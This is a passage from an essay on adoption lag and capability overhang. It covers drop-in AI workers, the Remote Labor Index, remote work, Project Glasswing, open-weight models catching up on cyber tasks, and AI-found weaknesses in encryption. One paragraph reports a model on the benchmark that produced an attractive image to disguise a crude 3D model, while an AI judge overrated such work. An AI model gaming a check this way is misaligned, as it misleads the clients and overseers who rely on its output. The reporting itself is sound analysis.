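Here *F*′ is the speed of the frontier when the capability was new. Suppose that at the start of 2030 the economy uses what AI could do at the start of 2025, and that the lag falls to two years during 2030. By the start of 2031 the economy uses what AI could do at the start of 2029, so it has taken up four years of progress in one year.

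| What happens to the lag | Years of frontier progress reaching the economy each year |
|---|---|
| It grows by half a year every year | 0.5 |
| It stays at five years | 1 |
| It falls from five years to two over ten years | 1.3 |
| It falls from five years to two in one year | 4 |

The top row of the table shows a problem with relying on slow uptake to spread the change out. While the frontier keeps moving, the economy can change at half its speed only if the lag keeps growing, and after twenty years the lag would be ten years longer than at the start. A slower pace therefore builds up an overhang of unused capability that could later come into use in a rush. Slow uptake avoids this permanently only if the frontier eventually slows down, or if the barriers to uptake never give way all at once.

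The formula treats the economy as one user with one lag. In reality, lags differ between firms, which makes a jump less likely. If the lag fell from five years to two in a tenth of firms each year, those firms would go through four years of progress in that year and the others one. The average would be 1.3 years, the same as in the gentle case. Individual firms could have a very difficult year while national figures changed little. The danger comes from causes that shorten the lag for many firms at once.

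A small amount of unused capability reached individual users suddenly when GPT-5 began to select models for them automatically. The barriers inside firms are harder to remove from outside.

### AI workers that need no reorganisation

Reorganisation is probably the main reason for the lag, so an AI system that firms could use without reorganising could shorten it for everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected developers to turn chatbots into something like a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. A firm would give it an account on the office messaging system, let it read the company's documents, and assign it projects that take a person weeks. The model would have to learn a firm's background as a new employee does, stay focused on one problem for a long time, and use a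 computer as people do.

Aschenbrenner thought unused capability would be released suddenly, in a "sonic boom". Less capable models take a lot of tedious work to install, because each firm has to change its procedures around them. A drop-in AI worker would take much less. If it arrived while firms were still installing earlier models, much of the value of several generations of AI could appear at once.

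Firms that expect such a worker also have a reason to wait for it. Suppose reorganising around today's AI costs a firm $1 million and saves $400,000 a year. That is a good investment over ten years. But if an agent that makes the reorganisation unnecessary will be on sale in two years, the firm recovers only $800,000 by then and does better to wait. If many firms reason this way, uptake looks slow until the agent goes on sale and then rises everywhere.

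The AI agents of 2025 were not drop-in replacements for human workers. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Programmers had capable agents by then, but nobody had built an equivalent for other kinds of work. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which graded Aschenbrenner's forecasts in mid-2026, judged that AI companies' revenue was well behind the path he had sketched and that people had not felt the leap he described. It left open his forecast that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

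Capability has risen steeply since then. The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete freelance projects, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a data analysis, well enough for a paying client to accept. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects come from 23 fields, took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November.

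These figures also show how a fairly smooth rise in capability can change firms' decisions abruptly. The average project in the index is worth about $580, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing for each one. Suppose a client spends the full $150 on the agent first and hires a person for $580 only if the result is unusable. The client saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 26% of the time. At a 15.8% success rate, each $150 attempt avoids an average of $92 in hiring costs, so the client should hire the person right away. At 41.3%, it avoids about $240, so the client should try the agent first on every project.

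However, someone has to decide whether the result is usable. Two hours of checking at $50 an hour would cancel the client's gain even at 41.3%. Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, but its estimates of two newer models' success rates were more than double what human judges found. One of those models had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, which was in fact crude, and a client who didn't open the 3D file would have paid for the work without noticing.

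The index also tests the drop-in worker under easy conditions. Each project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about the client's firm. Most employees rely on things nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late or which manager has to approve an exception. The 41.3% score is therefore much stronger evidence about work that firms already send to freelancers than about work they keep in-house. The overhang is most likely to come into use suddenly in outsourced work, because a client can switch from a freelancer to an agent without changing anything else.

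There may be a further threshold beyond success on single projects. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* suggests that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others and divide a project of any size among them. Usefulness would then jump when reliability passed that threshold, even if the technology had improved steadily. This seems most plausible for programming. On the Remote Labor Index, a project's length barely predicts whether an agent will succeed. Models still fail at transcribing music, which takes a skilled person little time, but they finish some projects that would take a person many hours. If different kinds of work become automatable at different times, for reasons unrelated to their length, the economy is less likely to cross a single threshold all at once.

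### New firms, competitors and recessions

An industry can change quickly even if its old firms don't, if startups displace them, as Amodei predicts. He thinks these startups would employ far fewer people and might be concentrated in a few places such as Silicon Valley. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economist's blog Offsetting Behaviour, adds that this could be hard to see in surveys. If a few small firms use AI intensively and take most of an industry's sales, the share of workers who rely on AI can stay low while the industry changes completely.

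Even very successful startups need time to grow. Suppose new firms have 1% of a market and double their share every year. They have 8% after three years and 32% after five, and pass half of the market in the sixth year. That is a long transition by the standards of AI. But about a third of the market changes hands in that sixth year, so workers in the old firms could have five fairly calm years and then a terrible one. Growth this fast is more plausible in accounting software or translation than in banking or hospitals, which newcomers can't easily enter.

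Competition can also push established firms to reorganise at the same time. Once one insurer uses AI to cut its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose customers, and a firm that had planned to reorganise over ten years may have to do it in two. So far there's little sign of this outside technology companies, and most firms don't yet face a competitor that has used AI to cut its prices sharply. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, reports a finding by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 share index.

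A competitive firm may also have good reasons to refuse a better AI system. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm choosing between an older system and a more capable one. The more capable system can do more damage if security fails, so a firm whose controls haven't kept up should give it less to do. In the model, the value of AI to the firm rises with the square of how widely the firm deploys it. If the security risk makes the firm deploy the new system a tenth less widely than the old one, the value falls by nearly a fifth, and the firm is better off keeping the old system.

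This does slow uptake, but uptake could still speed up suddenly, because many firms have the same security problem and buy their software from the same few suppliers. If a supplier solved the problem, or insurers agreed to cover the losses, those firms would all lose their reason to wait at about the same time. A shared barrier therefore carries a greater risk of a sudden rise in uptake than one that each firm has to overcome by itself, such as poor records or weak management.

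A recession is the most familiar event that could push many firms to use AI at once, since routine jobs in the United States disappeared mostly in recessions. It would give firms that had already tested AI a reason to stop hiring or to dismiss people whose work it could do. But firms in a recession also cut spending on projects that take years to pay off, such as redesigning a company around AI. So a recession would probably speed up uses that need little investment, such as customer support and routine drafting, and could delay those that require a redesign. The first recession after AI became capable may be worse for workers than the first years of AI were, even if firms make no technical progress during it.

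Firms expect some acceleration. In an international survey that Orrell describes, executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. They reported almost no net effect on employment so far. But executives' forecasts deserve some scepticism. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% said a year later that it had.

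### A search through several hundred technologies

If overhangs were usually released suddenly, the history of technology should contain many examples. The most systematic search is from AI Impacts, where Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technical progress, including a database of 135 technologies and 21 detailed case studies. He looked for cases in which something outside a technology stopped its progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then sped up until it returned to its old path. He found no good example.

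The closest example of a sudden release is the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947 because of the Second World War, and the record then rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Few people spent much money on fast cars, so this is weak evidence about an industry as large as AI. By contrast, when the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, even though other countries had continued to make alcohol during those thirteen years.

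Heninger gives several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked. An input to the technology may also improve more slowly without its main customer, as AI chips might if AI developers stopped buying them. He concludes that AI progress after a pause would probably resume at a similar or slower rate.

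His search is about paused development, so it is mainly relevant to hardware overhang. Slow uptake does not stop developers from improving AI, so capability keeps growing without any catch-up. Two of his three reasons hardly apply, because no ban has to be lifted and investors have not been driven away. The third applies in a weaker form. If firms buy little AI, developers earn less and should have less to spend on better models, which would eventually slow progress at the frontier and limit the overhang. This has hardly happened so far. By mid-2026, AI companies' revenue was behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, but investment was ahead of it.

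Heninger set aside one case that may be more relevant to slow uptake than the ones he was looking for. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, stalled, and then rose fast enough to return to its old trend. Most improvements had needed one major design change, but this one needed three changes to work together. An office that wants to hand work to AI may similarly need orderly records, clear liability and a new division of labour, and most of the gain may come only when the last of these is in place. This is a reason to expect sudden change within a firm or an industry, but not everywhere in the same year.

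In both electric power and Chinese manufacturing, capability came into use faster after a long delay, but the fast period lasted a decade or more in each case. Remote work spread much more quickly during the pandemic.

### Remote work in 2020

By 2019, office workers had had laptops, home broadband and video calls for more than ten years. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. But Americans worked only about 7% of their paid days from home, according to the economists Barrero, Bloom and Davis. That share had been doubling roughly every fifteen years.

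In the spring of 2020, the share of work done from home rose to about 60%. This exceeded the estimate of what was feasible partly because many people who couldn't work from home were not working at all. By 2023 the share had settled at about 28%, and it has stayed above a quarter since, so roughly two-fifths of the initial increase lasted. At the rate of growth before 2020, the rise from 7% to 28% would have taken about thirty years.

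The shift to remote work in 2020 is a clear case of people starting to use, within weeks, a capability they already had. The technology barely changed between February and April, but everyone had to use it at once. Before the pandemic, an employee who worked at home while colleagues met in the office missed conversations and risked looking lazy, and nobody could remove that disadvantage alone. It disappeared when whole offices went home together, and managers learned that most of the work still got done. Barrero, Bloom and Davis attribute the lasting increase in remote work to these good experiences, to the time and money people had spent equipping themselves, and to the loss of the stigma around working from home.

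The effects on offices were much slower. Tenants typically hold leases for several years, so many kept paying for half-empty floors. The share of American office space that was vacant rose from about 17% at the end of 2019 to about 20% in 2024, according to the analytics firm Moody's. Investors reacted sooner because they could foresee the lost rent. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in *Work From Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* that remote work had reduced the long-run value of New York's offices by around two-fifths. Cafes and shops that relied on office workers lost business immediately because their customers had no long-term contracts with them.

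When long contracts are in place, a sudden change in how people work can still affect other parts of the economy gradually. Employment contracts offer less protection than leases, especially in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff at short notice. A sudden increase in AI use would probably affect employment more slowly in countries with long notice periods and strong job protection, although employers there could still stop hiring.

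Remote work is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. Governments ordered people to stay at home, but no one is likely to order firms to use AI. And remote work mostly changed where people did their jobs, while AI can change which jobs exist. The shift to remote work shows that firms can overcome barriers of habit and coordination in a month, but few of them had to redesign themselves, so it doesn't show that they could do that as quickly.

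### Software and mathematics

Software development is the occupation where the lag has clearly shortened. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that within two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had helped its engineers move software to new systems in projects that would otherwise have been infeasible. Programmers could adopt each model quickly because their work was already in a form that AI can read and they can run a program to see whether it works. A team that uses an agent can also keep its existing tools and procedures for reviewing code.

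Coding agents have spread far more slowly among social scientists than among programmers, although many social scientists write code to analyse data and could buy the same agents at the same price. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports the results of an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Software therefore seems to have been unusually ready for AI, and other occupations have not simply followed it.

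Sudden job losses are also hard to find after this rapid uptake. When Amodei described engineers who no longer wrote their own code, he also agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects on the American labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. If so, fast uptake can harm people looking for a first job while existing staff keep theirs, much as happened with bank tellers. This kind of release would mostly not show up in official unemployment figures.

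Mathematics changed even faster, and it shows another way a sudden shock could happen. In February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer called his field "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by researchers in theoretical computer science, did not disagree, and compared AI to an early-career graduate student who is good at searching the literature and writing up drafts. But it warned that this could change quickly, noting that AI had now proved a new theorem, which it had not done a few months earlier.

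By November, Fable 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. This took 30 hours, and Hinchcliffe reports that about 1,000 agents worked on it together. A human-led project to formalise the theorem had started in 2024 with five years of funding.

Almost all of this came from much better theorem-proving systems, not from an overhang of powerful ones that mathematicians had left unused for years. Mathematicians could use the new systems almost immediately, because a proof needs no customers, licences or reorganised office, and a computer can check it. A lag this short protects people against the release of an overhang but exposes them fully to sudden progress. Most office workers have a long lag, which shields them from each new model while the amount of capability that could reach them later keeps growing.

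Software and mathematics also suggest that the next rapid change is most likely in work that is already digital, that someone can check easily, and that one person can hand over without asking anyone else. Translation, routine data analysis and some design work fit this description. Running a hospital ward or a planning department does not, and better models alone won't change that. An economy-wide jump would need several such digital occupations to change in the same year. A much more capable agent or a recession could cause that, but the changes in software and mathematics have not.

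### Slow the frontier, speed up use or prepare for a jump

Some people conclude that developers should slow down. They argue that an economy can absorb only so much new technology in a year, and that faster AI progress adds risk without much benefit because firms are still working out how to use earlier models. Critics reply that firms can skip generations. A company that starts using AI in 2027 doesn't have to use the 2023 models first, so rapid progress need not waste anyone's effort. Slowing down would also postpone benefits that don't depend on many people using AI, such as new results in science.

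The lag formula shows that slowing the frontier would limit how much more unused capability builds up, but would not reduce what has already built up. If AI had always progressed at half its actual speed, a fall in the lag from five years to two would bring only half as much change. But a pause that began today would not reduce a release over the next year, because at the end of that year, with a lag of two years, the economy would be using what AI could do a year before the pause began.

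OpenAI wants to close the gap by increasing the use of AI, and argues that the overhang won't disappear by itself. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that a small number of countries could pull ahead in ways that would be hard to reverse. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the company's programme for governments, which includes training schemes and AI for schools. Estonia has introduced ChatGPT in every secondary school. OpenAI sells the product it wants governments to use more, but its argument has some force, because steadily deepening use would leave less change to arrive suddenly. Reducing the lag by three years over a decade means about a third more change each year, while making the same reduction in a single year means four times as much change in that year.

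Whether that is worth doing depends on how likely a rush is. If the lag would have shrunk gradually anyway, a government that hurries firms along increases the number of workers looking for new jobs and gains little safety. It also matters which uses spread first. Amodei points out that firms can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the people they have. He expects the market to produce both eventually, but thinks there is some room to steer firms towards the second, which could give people more time to adapt. Encouraging that kind of use would reduce the overhang with less harm to workers than encouraging use in general.

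Governments can prepare for a jump without predicting how the lag will change. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning in advance and tying the plans to triggers, which are observable events that cause a government to reassess its assumptions. Their examples include an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would base safety and security measures on what AI can do, but they think governments can respond to workforce effects, such as displacement, once these are observed in the labour market.

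That division works if the overhang comes into use gradually but is risky otherwise. When the lag falls within a single year, displacement figures appear after most of the change has begun, and a government can't double its retraining capacity in a few months. Some workforce plans should therefore start when capability passes a threshold, even if that causes some false alarms. In the freelance example, trying an agent first becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 26%, not counting the cost of checking its work. The best agents passed that rate between July and November 2026, while executives were still reporting almost no effect on jobs.

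## Harms that arrive before economic uptake

The fifth premise is that AI does harm through economic uptake. That holds for mass unemployment but not for many crimes, since someone can use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't adopted AI. The time to prepare for such harms ends when one capable user gets the AI needed to cause them. For attacks on computers, that time now seems to be about half a year.

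### One attacker and many defenders

Most software has flaws. Some let an outsider read or change things they shouldn't, and an attacker needs only one that works. To remove a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who write and publish a fix, called a patch. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install the patch, and many will first test whether it breaks anything else.

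Suppose a hundred clinics hold copies of the same patient records, and each has a 97% chance of installing a patch in time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them install it in time is about 5%, and an attacker who wants the records needs only one clinic that didn't. In other attacks, each clinic that acts protects its own property, but the total damage still depends on how quickly many separate organisations act.

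A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox's developers usually keep detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This precaution may now give users less time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that a freely available AI model could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

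Slow uptake can make these harms worse, because AI also helps defenders. Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* describes a statement in which intelligence agencies urged organisations to use AI in their security work to find flaws earlier and respond faster. A hospital that takes two years to approve such a tool has to defend itself without it in the meantime, while criminals can use AI without going through an approval process.

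But slow uptake also protects firms in one respect, because every AI tool that a firm connects to its systems gives attackers another way in. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, partly by hijacking one of its own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new thing about the theft.

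### Adaptation buffers

Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer rests on the best model costing more to train every year while any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Governments can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier. It is much harder to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals, because more people could have it every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until officials had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

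Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying wide release, and forecasters can do so by recognising a dangerous capability sooner. If a capability first appears in April and becomes freely available in September, defenders have five months. They would have had eight if testers had shown convincingly in January that it was coming. An earlier forecast restricts nobody, though people may find a forecast easier to ignore than a working system.

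Many of the defences Toner suggests for this period don't involve AI. They include training the operators of power and water systems, planning for recovery after a major attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

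### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at attacking software than earlier ones, so on 7 April the company first released it to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them time to repair their software. The roughly 50 partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan, according to Quartz (2026). Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

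Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

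Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of these projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published two days before the general release.

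Some of this delay was normal. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic found that maintainers were overloaded, partly because other people were sending them poor AI-generated bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and AI could find new ones much faster.

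The backlog lasted longer than the nine weeks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records after about five months. Only about a tenth of the 26,153 possible flaws had reached a maintainer. One of Anthropic's lists showed 202 flaws fixed, and another showed 421. Even at the rate implied by the higher figure, maintainers would need about two more years to deal with the roughly 2,100 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not listed as fixed.

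The raw count probably exaggerates the danger. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, but other security experts also had doubts. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

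Firefox did well largely because one organisation, Mozilla, could test the code, write the fixes and send them to users. Businesses that used a weaker Claude model on their own code also made quick progress, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Nine weeks was far too short when different people had to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

### How soon freely available models catch up

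The partners had a nine-week head start over the public, but criminals gain most when a comparable open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer can't monitor its use, ban anyone or take it back, and users can often remove its safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested models on separate security tasks and on simulated company networks. In July, the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged that the best of these open-weight models, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from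 February 2026.

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the larger jump that Mythos Preview had made. Within weeks, the Chinese company Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for a while on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI thought no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason before. By 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and considered Z.ai's safeguards lax.

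Later measurements show similar gaps between open-weight and closed models. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models for the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model whose weights came out in November performed comparably to a closed model from June. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter gap in general ability for the same open-weight model.

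| Measured by | Ability | Leading open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Computer security | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |

So Glasswing's partners had a little under six months before Anthropic said that a comparable open-weight model was available, and everyone else had less than four months from the general release. Either period is long enough to repair a browser but much too short to clear a two-year backlog. The time until such models run on ordinary hardware also looks shorter than the couple of years that Toner estimates it often takes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the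 frontier within a year.

### The PHP flaws

A leak can leave defenders even less time. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes fears that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

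Closing a website gives its operators more time when they have hardly any left, but its users lose access. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks. It seems that closing websites was enough here, or that the fears were exaggerated.

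There were so many flaws that month, including the ones in PHP, that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency responders were under strain, and sees this as a sign that the system was working. Lambert expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. A responder who can handle one emergency the size of the PHP one may not manage three in the same week, so a shortage of security staff could cause delays, just as a shortage of training courses delays retraining.

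### Whether restricting access makes the shock worse

Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting access to models makes later shocks more sudden. Suppose AI gets one step better at attacking software every two months. If everyone can use each model as soon as it appears, defenders face one step at a time and can learn from small attacks. If developers instead restrict three successive models and an open-weight model then matches the third, most defenders face all three steps at once, without having used such a model to test their own systems.

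Restrictions also get harder to maintain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. Bernardi and colleagues add that limits on the spread of AI become less effective as more developers appear, and that they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

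Toner accepts much of this but still supports a short delay. The case against trying to contain a capability permanently doesn't rule out keeping it private for a few months while people repair their systems. In the steps example, nine weeks is about one step.

Glasswing supports the reply in several ways. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox protect millions of people who have never heard of Mythos Preview, so not every defender needs the model. Defenders outside the programme could also practise with models already on sale, which find many flaws too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. If so, the restriction mainly withheld the ability to exploit flaws, which attackers would want. Giving everyone the model would also have sent open-source maintainers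 even more reports, when they lacked the time to write patches.

The objection is stronger for organisations that run old or unusual software. A water company whose control system has no active maintainer gains nothing from a safer Firefox, and it could not test its own equipment with the restricted model. Secrecy can add to the problem. Quartz reported in May that Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, had argued that no contract should stop a participant from warning others about an urgent risk. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* described the company's plans to give many more defenders safe access to better tools, and to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

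A restriction therefore seems worthwhile if it is short and the people with early access can fix things for many others, and do so. It gets harder to justify the longer it lasts, because the untested defenders fall further behind and someone else becomes more likely to release an equivalent model.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent it. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods, and they say the public faces no immediate threat. They have not named the algorithms or said whether the weaknesses break them completely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography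 research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

The discovery would matter even if nobody outside the two companies had adopted these models. A great many organisations still have to respond to it. Each must find where it uses the old algorithms, replace them, and deal with equipment that can't accept an update. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies have called for a faster switch.

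Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Others will take longer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google is aiming for 2029 and that an American executive order had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the switch would be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organisations short of money or staff. If the weaknesses prove serious, a late switch will also not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

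The response is this quick only because preparations had begun for a different reason. Governments were worried that future quantum computers would break today's encryption, so they already had "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was changing its algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison 2026). American high schools helped factories electrify through a similar coincidence.

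The new standards may not be the last that organisations need. In separate research, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them. It found no practical way to break either, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, that affected no system in use. A weakness is easier to deal with when it is found before a scheme is in use, because nobody has to replace anything. For systems already in use, the American guidance stresses making algorithms easy to replace, which would make later switches faster.

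Some people want to restrict AI companies' research on cryptography. The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, reply that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The open-weight gaps give some support to that reply. Secrecy also does harm, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide what to replace first.

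### Inside the AI laboratories

Slow uptake also gives societies less time to adapt if the companies that build AI are quick to use it. The two companies found the weaknesses in encryption with models that no customer could buy. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan open-source software while only its chosen partners had access, and Amodei has said that some of the company's engineers let AI write nearly all their code. AI companies can use a new model before it goes on sale, their staff know how to use it, and much of their work is programming.

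Narayanan's argument that slow uptake also holds back capability is much weaker for AI research than for nursing or law. An AI laboratory can use its latest model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, even if hospitals and insurers are still deciding whether to buy an earlier one.

How much this speeds up progress depends on the parts of research that AI doesn't do. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes it five times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 68. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take 60 days, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. The gain grows as AI takes over those tasks, until the supply of computing power becomes the main limit.

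Faster progress inside laboratories would also make an adaptation buffer less useful. If frontier models improve twice as fast while open-weight models stay five months behind, defenders still have five months, but twice as much new capability arrives in that time.

People outside AI laboratories may not see how the laboratories use their own models. Lawfare argues that rules focused on model releases miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use. A buffer that starts when the public first sees a capability starts late if a laboratory has already been using it for months. Sarma and colleagues propose a trigger of AI automating more than half of AI research, but governments can act on it only if laboratories tell them how much of their research AI is doing.

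## How the time has been used so far

The third premise is that people notice what is coming and use the time to prepare. Computer security teams had only months to prepare for AI models that are good at attacking software. Governments have had the four years since ChatGPT's release to prepare for AI's effects on work, and most of the workers who might be displaced still have their jobs. Many people have noticed that these effects are coming, but few of the programmes that would help displaced workers have grown.

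### Fewer openings for young workers

The clearest sign of harm so far is among people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

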